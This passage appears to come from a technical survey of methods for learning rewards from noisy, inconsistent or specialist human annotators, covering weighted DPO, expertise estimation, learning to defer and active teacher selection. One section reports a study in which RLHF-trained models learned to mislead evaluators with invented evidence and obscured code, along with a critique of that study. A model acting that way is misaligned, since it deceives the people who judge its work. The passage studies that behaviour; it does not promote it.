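| w = 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | Counts in full, as in ordinary DPO |
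| w = 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| w = 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Counts as a vote for the other answer |

Crowd-BT uses the same formula with one weight per annotator. A weight w below one half reverses a label, whereas a low β in the Boltzmann formula can only weaken it. The program first trains the model with ordinary DPO. It then keeps w at 1 for labels that match the model's predictions or only mildly contradict them, lowers w for labels that strongly contradict them, and repeats the training with the new weights.

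In one test, Luo and colleagues reversed a random share of 19,852 labels and compared models trained on the altered labels with a model trained by DPO on the originals. With 30% of labels reversed, their model won 55.1% of the comparisons, and one trained by ordinary DPO won 34.5%. A rival method, PLC-DPO, did about as well as theirs, with 54.0%. Their method also won 52.8% with no labels reversed, so some of its advantage does not come from undoing the added errors.

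The method found only about 30% of the reversed labels and wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of the others. A single label gives little evidence of whether it was reversed. If a label is as likely to be reversed as not, and one answer is worth 2 more than the other, even a system given those values would be wrong 12% of the time about whether the label was reversed. The paper's proofs that the method finds the reversed labels apply to a simpler model, not to these language-model tests.

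Both methods depend on most of the labels being right. On the data that Horter and colleagues used, the first round of DPO would probably learn the biased answers, and the program would then lower the weights of the sound labels. Even when most labels are right, errors are harder to undo if they follow a pattern. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, the method they tested reduced the error in the estimated preferences by 40% compared with DPO when labels were reversed at random, but by 21% when the reversals depended on a feature of the answers.

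### Annotators who contradict themselves

These methods assume that each annotator has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question this by comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found 683 cases in which one person rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 19.9% of these cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

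In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the corresponding figure was 35.7%. That overstates the problem, because four of the seven pairs of requests differed in ways that should affect the rating. On the three pairs with the same meaning, about 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version of the same request 0.

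The researchers classified 44 cases from PRISM in which the exchange was exactly the same. In 25, they judged that the annotator had no real preference, as with the greeting, and they would exclude these answers. In 14, the annotator seemed to have formed a view on the spot, for example about whether a neutral answer on Kanye West as a role model was balanced or evasive. The researchers would improve the questions that produce such answers. Four cases looked like carelessness or confusion about the task, for which they would fix the task or screen annotators. One looked like a real but unsettled opinion, which they would train on. A single β would treat all four kinds of answer as different amounts of the same noise.

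The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators also rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The difference in ratings may partly be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce better reward functions.

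### Answers that persuade the evaluator

An evaluator's reliability may also change as the model learns what evaluators approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained on a stand-in for human approval. Thirty-five people had three minutes to check each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

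| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward learned from judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward learned from general chatbot votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. Wen and colleagues report that the trained model invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. If evaluators accept about two thirds of wrong answers, their verdicts on those answers are less accurate than random guesses, so no positive β can describe them.

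Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on these numbers in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the code and attribute much of the evidence to major bugs, which they say made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

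### Error or a different view

A label can disagree with the others because the annotator has different values. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which everyone values the first of two answers at 0.5. For the second, 90% of people give a value of 1, but the other 10% find it offensive and value it at −10. The first answer is better on average (0.5 against −0.1), but the second wins 56% of comparisons, so standard training favours it.

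Reliability weights could further reduce the minority's influence. Huang and colleagues' method assumes that each comparison has one underlying preference. They say this need not be an objectively correct answer, but people who kept objecting would still look unreliable. Luo and colleagues' method would treat an objection with a weight of zero as a vote for the offensive answer, though the suspect labels in their language-model tests kept weights above one half.

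Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model decides which choices people really meant. They respond that they reinterpret choices only where psychological experiments have long shown that people reason badly. This defence is convincing for the Linda problem, which has a correct answer, but it would not justify giving less weight to someone's opinion about an offensive joke.

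One way to tell disagreement from error is to ask people the same question again, reworded or in a different order. Someone who gives the same answer each time probably means it. Ghafouri and colleagues note that such checks miss differences of interpretation. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can answer consistently. The checks also can't expose a bias that someone applies every time.

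Another approach is to collect more information from each person. Shirali and colleagues prove that no number of anonymous comparisons is enough to determine which answer is best on average across groups with different values. Pairs of judgements from the same person allow an approximate correction. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), choices between two answers are not enough to identify hidden types of annotator, but rankings of three or more answers can be.

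If every group labels every comparison, DPO can learn the average, but with more than three groups it has to discard every comparison the groups disagree on. The remaining labels still reflect how strongly people feel, because a group that finds an answer offensive will almost never join a unanimous vote for it. In a test with three simulated groups, training only on unanimous comparisons raised agreement with the true average from 67.4% to 71.7%. Fitting a separate reward function for each group and averaging them would use all the labels, but would require training and storing more models. Shirali and colleagues add that using the average is itself a policy choice, since a policymaker might want to give more weight to disadvantaged people.

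## Experts who are each good at a different part of the task

A person may judge computer code well and medical advice badly, but most of the weighting methods described so far give each person one weight for everything. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time about foundations and 50% about roofs, and another has the opposite record. On a test with equal numbers of both questions, each scores 70%, so a method with one weight per person counts them equally. Their disagreements are then settled at random, and the method is right 70% of the time. Asking each adviser only about their stronger subject would raise that to 90%.

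In 2018, Das and colleagues suggested choosing experts by sub-task but did not develop the idea. Daniels-Koch and Freedman turned it into a test for preference-based reinforcement learning in *The Expertise Problem* (2022). They note that such specialists already exist. In an earlier project that trained people to judge summaries, some came to specialise in Reddit posts and others in CNN articles.

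### Four teachers with different specialities

In their model, teachers choose by the Boltzmann formula, but β depends on the two clips being compared as well as on the teacher. Each of the four simulated teachers has a speciality, which is a point in the range of possible behaviour. The four points are evenly spaced. A teacher's β is 1 when both clips match the speciality and falls along a bell curve as either clip moves away from it:

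β = exp(−(d₁² + d₂²))

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two clips' distances from the teacher's speciality, in units that set the width of the curve. In a made-up example, the clips show a robot walking, and the teachers specialise in speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table shows how well the best-placed teacher does when one clip is worth 2 more than the other.

| Speeds in the two clips | Highest β of any teacher | Chance of picking the better clip |
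|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 88% |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.61 | 77% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.37 | 68% |
| 1 and 4 | 0.007 | 50% |

Nobody can answer the question in the last row, although each clip falls within somebody's speciality. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call such questions inter-domain queries. A house builder would have the same difficulty choosing between a house with excellent foundations and a poor roof and a house with poor foundations and an excellent roof. The foundations engineer and the roofer can each judge only their own part of the house.

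The researchers trained PEBBLE, the learner that TriTrust also builds on, with these teachers on two simulated tasks. In cartpole, a cart moves to keep a pole balanced, and in walker, a two-legged robot has to walk. PEBBLE normally asks about pairs of clips on which several copies of its reward network disagree. The researchers also tried asking about pairs of similar clips, which avoids most inter-domain queries, and a mixture of the two methods. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final return over five runs, out of a maximum of 1,000.

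| Who answers | Which pairs | Cartpole | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random teacher | Disputed | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most competent teacher | Disputed | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most competent teacher | Similar | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most competent teacher | Mixture | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

The paper calls the gain from choosing the most competent teacher significant on both tasks. The gain on walker is far too large to be due to chance, but the cartpole runs varied so much that, by a standard test, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. The differences between the three ways of choosing pairs could also be due to chance.

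Asking only about similar clips has drawbacks, which may explain the lower score on cartpole. Two similar clips usually have similar rewards, so the system learns little from each answer. It also has to work out how a slow walk compares with a fast one from a chain of comparisons between neighbouring speeds, and errors add up along the chain.

The most important limitation is that Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the method each teacher's true β for every question. In the problem they describe, a learner lacks this information and must work out who is reliable about what, but the experiments skip that step. The scores therefore measure the benefit of knowing each teacher's competence perfectly. The researchers say that always picking the most competent teacher is not feasible with real people. They suggest estimating expertise from how much a teacher's answers to similar questions vary, or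 training a network to predict it alongside the reward, and report that early attempts were difficult.

### Estimating competence part by part

In *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise*, Czempin and colleagues take up the second suggestion. As Hosseini and colleagues describe the method, it learns a reward function from a fixed set of comparisons while also learning a coefficient for each annotator that can change with the situation. This coefficient multiplies the difference in reward, as β does in the Boltzmann formula. It cannot fall below zero, so the system can ignore an annotator's answers but never reverse them. The main setting assumes that no annotator is consistently wrong.

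The method also uses a small set of trusted comparisons to select the final model. Training produces many successive versions, and the researchers keep the one that does best on this set. The rest of the training doesn't require comparisons with known answers.

Letting competence vary with the situation makes it even harder to separate β from the gap, because we can infer only their product from an annotator's answers. If each person has a single β, comparisons on other subjects help to separate the two, because the same β applies there. They no longer help if every annotator's β can be different for foundations.

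This ambiguity does little harm in a contextual bandit, the setting that Czempin and colleagues study. The system sees a situation, picks one action and receives a reward, and nothing it does affects later situations. Doubling all the gaps in one situation leaves the same action best. But in a task with many steps, the rewards add up, so a system that overestimates the gaps for foundations will spend too much on them and too little on the roof.

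Other researchers have used labels and demonstrations to estimate where each expert is competent. *Modeling Annotator Expertise*, an early method for labelled data, estimates the true labels together with each annotator's reliability, which can vary across examples. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* does something similar for people who demonstrate a task to a machine, each skilled in a different part of the environment. Its model learns how to act and which demonstrators to copy in each part, without being told who is skilled, and it consistently improved on methods that treat all demonstrators alike.

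Even a single skill score per person can be hard to estimate without known answers. *REALM* (2026) fine-tunes language models on labels from annotators of unequal skill and gives each annotator an expertise score between 0 and 1. The scores ranked the annotators correctly in all fifteen of its main tests. When questions had more than two possible answers, annotators with a true score of 0.9 received estimates between 0.81 and 0.99. But on PIQA, a set of questions with two possible answers, the reliable annotator's estimate was 0.28. With two options, it is harder to tell knowledge from lucky guessing. Preference comparisons usually have two options as well, so expertise may be hard to estimate from them too.

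Estimating a separate score for each sub-task also leaves less evidence for each score. If an expert is right 70% of the time, 100 checked answers give an estimate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Dividing those answers evenly among ten sub-tasks leaves ten for each and raises the standard error to about 14 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish an expert who is good on roofs from an average one. A common compromise in statistics is to start from the expert's overall record and adjust it as evidence about the sub-task arrives. For example, if the overall record counts as much as ten answers, an expert with an 80% overall record who gets two out of five questions about roofs right might receive an estimate of 67% for roofs.

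Methods that rely on agreement can also fail with specialists, because a specialist is often the only person who knows a subject. A method like TriTrust that estimated trust separately for each sub-task would need a reliable majority on every sub-task. The specialist's consistent answers can still stand out if the other four advisers only guess about foundations, but if the four share a misconception, the method will rate the specialist as unreliable on foundations. This can happen even if all five are reliable on most of the job.

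### Why the best single expert is the wrong target

The methods above judge each answer separately, but in a task with many steps, one expert's choice changes the situation the next expert faces. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) studies a learner with several guides, each of which can do the whole task, but imperfectly. For a self-driving car, the guides might be human drivers and simple control programs.

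In one example, a path branches repeatedly. One guide always turns left and the other always turns right. Following either guide alone earns a reward of 1/2. Switching between them once can earn 3/4, and switching twice can earn 1, the maximum. A system that tested both guides and then followed only the better one would never earn more than 1/2, however accurate its test.

In a similar made-up example, builders A and B each have their own way of doing a house's foundation, walls and roof, and some combinations fit together better than others.

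| Foundation | Walls | Roof | Value of the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | 0.5 |
| A | B | B | 0.75 |
| A | B | A | 1 |
| B | B | B | 0.6 |
| Any other combination | | | 0 |

Builder B is the better single choice, but the best house uses A's foundation, B's walls and A's roof. Giving the builders weights doesn't help. Picking one at random for each stage produces a house worth 0.36 on average, less than either builder would achieve alone. Cheng and colleagues likewise point out that a fixed mixture of guides can do very badly even if only one guide is bad.

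A more promising rule is to follow whichever guide has the highest value in the current state. A guide's value is the total reward the system can expect if that guide takes over now and finishes the task. Cheng and colleagues prove that this rule does at least as well as the best single guide from every state. After the system follows the best guide for one step, the reward from that step plus the guide's value in the new state equals, on average, the guide's original value. If another guide has a higher value in the new state, the system switches and expects to do better, and otherwise it continues with the same guide and loses nothing.

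But the rule can miss the best plan, as it does with the house. At the start, A would finish with a house worth 0.5 and B with one worth 0.6, so the system follows B. Once B's foundation is in place, switching to A would produce a worthless house, so the system stays with B and ends up with 0.6. It rejects A's foundation because the estimate of 0.5 assumes that A would also build the walls and the roof.

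Cheng and colleagues therefore look one step ahead, scoring each available action by how well the best single guide could finish from the state that follows. B could finish a house worth 0.75 on A's foundation, while the best finish on B's foundation is worth 0.6, so the system chooses A's foundation. It then chooses B's walls, because A can finish from there with a house worth 1.

Looking ahead can also help when one guide is better than the others in every state. The simpler rule then copies that guide, including its mistakes, while the look-ahead rule can improve on it.

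Looking one step ahead is not always enough. If B's foundation followed by A's walls and roof were worth 0.8 instead of zero, the look-ahead rule would compare 0.8 with 0.75, start with B's foundation, and finish with a house worth 0.8, although one worth 1 was available. Both rules are based on the assumption that a single guide will complete the job, which is wrong whenever the system switches again later. Cheng and colleagues give an example in which the simpler rule finds the best plan while the look-ahead rule earns 3/4, and show that swapping a few rewards reverses the result.

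A system could avoid these mistakes by considering every sequence of guides, but the number of sequences grows quickly. With two builders, three stages give eight sequences and twenty stages give about a million.

### Learning what each guide is worth

In practice, a learner doesn't know the guides' values, so it has to estimate them. In MAMBA, the algorithm Cheng and colleagues propose, the learner acts for a random number of steps, then hands over to a randomly chosen guide and records the reward that follows. Repeating this shows how well each guide completes the task from different states. The learner then improves its own behaviour using the highest of the estimated values.

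MAMBA also has a setting, λ, that determines how far ahead it looks. At λ = 0 it looks one step ahead and then relies on the guides' values. At λ = 1 it uses the full results of its own behaviour, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, which can find the best plan but needs much more experience. In a pole-balancing test with one guide, λ = 0.9 gave better results than λ = 0, and λ = 0.5 gave the worst.

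In tests on four simulated control tasks, with partly trained neural networks as guides, MAMBA learned faster than both ordinary reinforcement learning and a method that imitates only the best guide. Adding guides that were weaker overall could still help, presumably because they did better in some states. The benefit shrank on the more complex tasks, where the learner had to estimate more values from the same amount of experience.

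These guides could act on demand in any state, thousands of times, which no human expert would do. MAMBA doesn't need to be given the correct action in each state, but like the Pac-Man program by Yamagata and colleagues, it needs a true score for its attempts.

### Passing each case to whoever is most likely to be right

Some systems only have to decide who should handle each case. In learning to defer, a classifier can label a case itself or pass it to one of several experts. A hospital's program might label clear scans and send each of the others to a particular radiologist.

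Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, state the ideal rule. Let p be the probability of the most likely label, given everything in the case, and let a be the highest probability that any expert will label this case correctly:

- If a ≥ p, pass the case to that expert.
- Otherwise, the classifier gives the most likely label.

*The Expertise Problem* needs this rule, with competence estimated separately for each case. The rule is ideal only for a system that uses one answer per case, because a majority vote among several good experts can be more accurate than any one of them.

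Under the ideal rule, another expert can never make the system worse, because it can ignore anyone who doesn't help. Liu and colleagues found that in practice extra experts often did make it worse. The usual training method treats the labels and the experts as one list of options. For each training case, it rewards the correct label and every expert who gave that label. The shares that the system learns then have to add up to 1 across the whole list:

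share of a label = P(label) / (1 + A)
share of an expert = P(expert is right) / (1 + A)

A is the sum of the experts' probabilities of being right, so it grows with each added expert. In a made-up example, a picture shows a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, and each expert is right 60% of the time.

| Experts available | Share for "cat" | Share for "dog" | Share for each expert |
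|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | – |
| One | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Eight | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

"Cat" has the largest share in every row, so with unlimited data the system would still make the right decision. With limited data, such small differences are hard to learn, and the classifier becomes less accurate.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a second effect of the same method. A case that six experts label correctly counts seven times as much in training as it would for a classifier alone. Such cases tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them and neglects difficult ones, where the choice between classifier and expert matters most.

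Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with simulated experts on dogs. Each expert was 85% accurate on five breeds and 75% accurate on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Increasing the number of experts from four to 20 raised the system's error rate from 42.7% to 48.0%, even though the added experts specialized in different breeds. With another common version of the training method, the error rate rose from 45.8% to 66.6%.

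### Rewarding one expert at a time

Liu and colleagues' remedy is PiCCE ("pick the confident and correct expert"). For each training case, it rewards only the expert that the system currently rates highest among those who gave the right label. The sum A in the formula then becomes the probability that at least one expert is right, which can't exceed 1. In the cat example, the gap between the two labels' shares stays at 0.20 or more however many experts join. On the dog photographs, the error rate with 20 experts was 41.3%, slightly lower than with four.

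The researchers also used two sets of biomedical images that real people had labelled. The table gives the average error rate of the whole system over three runs.

| Images and training method | 2 experts | 8 experts |
|---|---|---|
| MiceBone, usual method | 15.17% | 16.72% |
| MiceBone, PiCCE | 15.23% | 13.35% |
| Chaoyang, usual method | 1.32% | 3.35% |
| Chaoyang, PiCCE | 1.22% | 2.04% |

PiCCE did better than the usual method with eight experts on both sets, but on Chaoyang its errors still rose as the number of experts grew. A version of PiCCE built on the other common training method improved with more experts on both sets. The usual method also left more cases to people. On MiceBone, its classifier handled 61% of cases with two experts and 44% with eight, while PiCCE's handled 69% and 61%.

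Montreuil and colleagues point out that PiCCE can fail to use specialists. When two experts both label a case correctly, PiCCE raises the score of the one it already rates higher and lowers the other's. A small advantage at the start of training can therefore grow until the system stops using the lower-rated expert, even where that expert is better. In a simulation with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist for cases that the specialist and another expert both got right, although the specialist was the better choice.

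Their alternative is to stop making the experts compete. One part of the program learns to label cases in the ordinary way. For each expert, a separate part learns to predict whether that expert will be right about a given case. If u is the current prediction and t is 1 when the expert was right and 0 when they were wrong, each training case moves the expert's score in proportion to:

t − u

This expression doesn't include other experts' answers, so one expert's success can't lower another's score. The system then applies the ideal rule directly to its estimates. In the rare-specialist simulation, the system chose the specialist 99.4% of the time.

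Montreuil and colleagues also tested their method with people who had labelled small photographs for the CIFAR-10H dataset. With pools of five, ten and 20 annotators, it had the highest overall accuracy of the methods they compared, and its classifier's accuracy stayed at about 89% or better. One competing method's classifier fell from 89% with five annotators to 47% with 20.

The gains from consulting experts were sometimes small. With 32 simulated experts, the system was right 91.9% of the time, compared with 90.8% for a classifier alone. In another test, five trained models served as experts on types of forest. The system was right 93.4% of the time, but its own classifier was right 94.1% of the time, so passing cases to the experts seems to have reduced accuracy.

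### What a planner can do without an answer key

Each of these methods gets its information about competence from a different source.

| Method | What it needs to know |
|---|---|
| Most competent teacher (Daniels-Koch and Freedman) | Every teacher's true competence on every question |
| Czempin and colleagues | Some trusted comparisons, to choose the final model |
| *REALM* | No correct answers, but labels from several annotators |
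| MAMBA (Cheng and colleagues) | The reward from each completed attempt |
| Learning to defer (Liu and colleagues; Montreuil and colleagues) | The correct label for every training case, and each expert's answer |

PGPlanner has neither correct answers nor trusted comparisons, so it can't use learning to defer as it stands. Someone could write test questions for each type of task, but a job with ten types would need 100 questions at ten per type.

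The planner can, however, simulate a complete plan and count its steps, and that count could serve as the reward in a method like MAMBA. At each task, the planner would complete the plan once with each expert's rules alone. It could then follow the expert whose plan was shortest, or look one step ahead. With three experts and four possible methods, looking ahead would mean completing 12 plans per decision, and some would run out of time.

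Experts who give advice only when asked also leave gaps. A roofer may have no rule for foundations, so the planner would have to fill in the rest of the plan. A long plan might then reflect the planner's poor choices rather than the roofer's advice.

Plan length also measures only one kind of competence, the ability to avoid wasted steps. That is useful in Freecell or the Towers of Hanoi, where shorter solutions are better. But when planning a real house, an adviser who recommends a shallow foundation would produce a shorter plan than one who recommends a safe depth, and the planner would learn to trust the adviser whose foundation is unsafe.

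## Deciding whom to ask, and when

Even a planner that knew exactly what each expert was good at would have to decide whether a question was worth asking, because experts charge for their time and stopping to ask may delay useful work. Freedman and colleagues (first posted in 2023, published in a journal in 2026) treat this as a choice the system makes at every step between acting on what it knows and paying an expert to tell it more.

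This problem is called a hidden utility bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, a player chooses among several slot-machine levers, called arms, and learns what they pay by pulling them. In the hidden version, pulling an arm produces an item whose value the player can't see. To learn about the values, the player can pay a teacher to compare two items drawn at random. Teachers differ in β and in their fees. The player tries to maximize total earnings, with later earnings counting for a little less.

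In the paper's main example, a system recommends conferences to a PhD student, who reads one paper a day. The items are types of paper, the arms are conferences and the teachers are professors. On days when the system asks a professor, it makes no recommendation. The last two columns give each conference's average value for two sets of utilities.

| Conference | Application papers | Benchmark papers | Theory papers | Value if utilities are 8, 5, 1 | Value if utilities are 6, 5, 1 |
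|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 2.8 |

In both cases, application papers are the most useful and theory papers the least, but the best conference differs. ICLR is better than ICML only if the gap in usefulness between application and benchmark papers is more than a third of the gap between benchmark and theory papers. A system that learned only the order of the three types could not tell which of the two conferences is better.

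### What a less reliable teacher reveals

The three professors in the example have β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The table adds a made-up fourth professor with a β of 1 and shows how often each would prefer an application paper to a benchmark paper.

| Professor | Gap of 1 (utilities 6 and 5) | Gap of 3 (utilities 8 and 5) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| β = 0.01 | 50.25% | 50.75% |
| β = 1 | 73% | 95% |
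| β = 50 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The professor with β = 50 gives the same answers whether the gap is 1 or 3, so asking again never helps to tell the two cases apart. The professor with β = 1 makes about five mistakes in 20 answers if the gap is 1, and about one if it is 3. In principle, even the professor with β = 0.01 will sometimes be more informative than the best one, as Freedman and colleagues say, but it would take 40,000 answers from this professor to separate the two cases by even two standard errors.

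Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a standard measure of how much an answer reveals. For the size of a single gap, it comes to:

information = β² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance that the teacher picks the better item. The information is close to zero for a teacher who guesses, because β is close to zero, and for one who never errs, because 1 − p is close to zero. The most informative teacher for a given comparison is one for whom β times the gap is about 2.4, which means they pick the better item about 92% of the time.

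All of this relies on errors following the Boltzmann model, because the system infers the gap in utility from the error rate. Suppose the true utilities are 6, 5 and 1, and a teacher presses the wrong button 5% of the time regardless of the papers. The system would infer that the two gaps are equal and recommend ICLR, although ICML is better, and more answers would make it more confident in this mistake.

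### When a question is worth its price

Freedman and colleagues' method, Active Teacher Selection, keeps a probability for every possible combination of utilities and conference contents. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each paper and each answer. The system must trade reward now against better information later, which makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard type of planning problem with hidden facts. Solving such a problem exactly is usually infeasible, so the method draws possible worlds according to its current probabilities, simulates sequences of questions and recommendations in them, and picks the first move that leads to the highest average reward. Beyond a certain depth, it assumes that the system keeps recommending whichever conference looks best.

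In a made-up example, the system knows what each conference publishes, and asking the professor a question uses up one day but has no other downside. The utilities are equally likely to be 8, 5 and 1 or 1, 5 and 8. Without asking, the best choice is ICML, worth 4.9 a day on average. One answer from the professor, who has β = 50, settles the order and raises the average to 6.3. The system loses 4.9 on the day it asks and gains 1.4 a day afterwards, which makes up the loss within four days.

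Now suppose the system knows the order and is unsure only whether application papers are worth 8 or 6. ICLR is worth 5.8 on average and ICML 5.4. Knowing the answer would raise the average to just 5.9. In the experiments each day counted 1% less than the day before, and at that rate an extra 0.1 on every later day is worth 9.9 in total. The system would lose more than that by spending two days on questions, and learning the answer from the professor with β = 1 might take 20 days. The system should stop asking and recommend ICLR, even though it doesn't know which conference is better.

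If asking did not use up a day, small improvements would more often justify it. A company, for example, can question annotators while its product keeps running.

### Tests on conferences and vaccines

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. One baseline chose its actions at random, and another recommended random conferences without asking anyone. Three other baselines followed a fixed schedule, as most language-model training does. They explored for 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimated the utilities once, and then always recommended the conference that looked best.

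Active Teacher Selection earned the most discounted reward and estimated the utilities most accurately. It found the best conference about as often as the two longer schedules, but asked fewer questions early on. It also continued to ask occasional questions throughout, whereas learning stopped under the fixed schedules.

However, the fixed schedules were weak baselines. They relied on the middle professor, who, with a β of 0.01, prefers a paper worth 8 to one worth 1 only 52% of the time. A fixed schedule using the best professor would have been a fairer test of whether timing matters.

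The researchers also compared choosing a teacher with getting one at random. With random teachers, the system usually failed to identify the best conference and earned less. But two of the three teachers answer almost at random, so about two in three questions were wasted, and the gain from choosing presumably came from asking the best teacher. Choosing would matter less in a pool of similarly good teachers. The tests also don't show that asking a less reliable teacher helps, because none of the three makes mistakes at a useful rate.

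When the researchers raised the professors' fees, the system asked less often, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less.

A second study applied the method to a simulated vaccine trial. The arms were two vaccines and no vaccine, the items were symptoms, and the "teachers" were a symptom survey, an antigen test and a laboratory RT-PCR test for COVID-19. Vaccine A was worth 7.5 per patient, Vaccine B 5.75 and no vaccine 5. The baseline that picked arms at random and never ran a test earned slightly more than Active Teacher Selection, but it never learned which vaccine was better. Active Teacher Selection and the fixed schedules both identified the better vaccine, though the fixed schedules used far more testing.

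Freedman and colleagues suggest that the baseline did well because it avoided the high cost of tests. By their figures, most of that cost is lost reward, not fees. The most expensive test has a fee of 0.31, but it also uses up a step in which a randomly chosen arm would have earned about 6.1 on average. The score also excludes everything after the trial, when giving everyone Vaccine A would be worth about 1.4 more per patient than choosing at random.

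### Estimating β

The method needs to know each teacher's β. If it doesn't, it can give several teachers the same pair of items and count how often each picks the better one:

β × gap = ln(share right / share wrong)

A teacher who is right 73% of the time has log-odds of 1.0, and one who is right 95% of the time has log-odds of 2.9, so the second teacher's β is about three times the first's. This comparison requires a pair of items where somebody already knows which is better. If the system doesn't know the difference in utility between the two items, it learns only the ratios between teachers' β values. Those ratios are enough for choosing a conference but not for judging whether a question is worth its fee, because the fee is in units of utility.

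In 100 simulations with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. The paper calls this accurate. The procedure sets the larger estimate to 1, so most of the error must fall on the teacher whose true value is 0.01. The procedure can therefore separate a competent teacher from a very poor one, but it would often fail to rank two poor ones correctly.

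The vaccine study took its β values from published data on the tests' sensitivity, but seems to have put them on the wrong scale. The values are 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54, which would make the tests right 59%, 79% and 93% of the time if the utilities of a healthy and an infected patient differed by 1. In the study they differ by 7.5, so even the survey would be right 94% of the time. The simulated tests may therefore have been much more accurate than the real ones.

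Freedman and colleagues also warn that estimates of β could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background. A system with biased estimates would ask some groups too rarely and miss their views. They recommend auditing the estimates and setting fairness rules for who gets asked.

### Looking one answer ahead

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler method that needs no long-range planning. It draws a random pair of items, calculates how much each teacher's answer would be expected to reduce the error in the system's beliefs, and asks the teacher with the largest expected reduction. The paper tests this on restaurants described by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they were vegan-friendly, using 21 simulated teachers with β values from 0 to 4 and 100 runs of 100 questions each.

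The method learned the reward better than always asking the most reliable teacher, asking a random one, or always asking one with β = 1. It started with highly reliable teachers, whose answers quickly showed which features were good or bad, then moved to less reliable ones to learn how much each feature mattered. This is better evidence for the value of imperfect teachers than the conference tests, because the pool included teachers who erred at useful rates. But the simulated teachers followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, and the system was given each teacher's β.

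The one-step method only learns, with no fees to pay and no recommendations to make. It would therefore keep asking whether application papers are worth 8 or 6 long after the answer had stopped being useful enough to justify the effort of asking.

### Choosing the question as well

Both methods take the question as given and choose only the teacher. Liu and colleagues choose the question and teacher together. They also let each teacher's β vary by topic, which accounts for specialists in a way that a single β per person can't. With several features, the information from all the answers forms a matrix. Their method picks the question and teacher that most increase the matrix's determinant, which is large only if the answers give precise information about every feature.

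Researchers have proved that the most reliable teacher is not always the most informative, and conclude that developers should not ask only lawyers to judge answers about law. This advice depends on the Boltzmann assumption. A non-lawyer's random mistakes could reveal how much better one answer is than another, but a misconception common among non-lawyers would mislead the system.

The table compares versions of the method in a simulation with 20 teachers and 1,000 answers, and on PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings. For PRISM, each version learned a reward function from 5,000 comparisons, then used it to pick the best of two to four answers that people had already scored out of 100.

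| What the method chooses | Simulation: error in reward weights | PRISM: average score of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question and teacher | 1.25 | 69.7 |
| Question only | 1.48 | 68.4 |
| Teacher only | 2.16 | 69.3 |
| Neither | 3.30 | 68.7 |

In the simulation, choosing the question mattered more than choosing the teacher. On PRISM, choosing only the question did slightly worse than choosing neither, and the full method beat random selection by about 1 point. That margin fell to 0.5 points when the program selected comparisons in batches of 100 instead of 50.

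The "teachers" in PRISM were 14 groups of annotators answering questions on 22 topics, which gives 308 values of β. The researchers estimated these from preference data before the selection began, so the 5,000 comparisons do not include all the data the method needs. They also set β to 1 for every group on the first topic to fix the scale. Fixing one value would have been enough, and fixing all 14 assumes that the groups are equally reliable on that topic. In simulations, the method stayed stable when its β values were too high by up to 3, although the true values ranged only from 0 to 2. The researchers did not test values that were too low.

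### Query budgets

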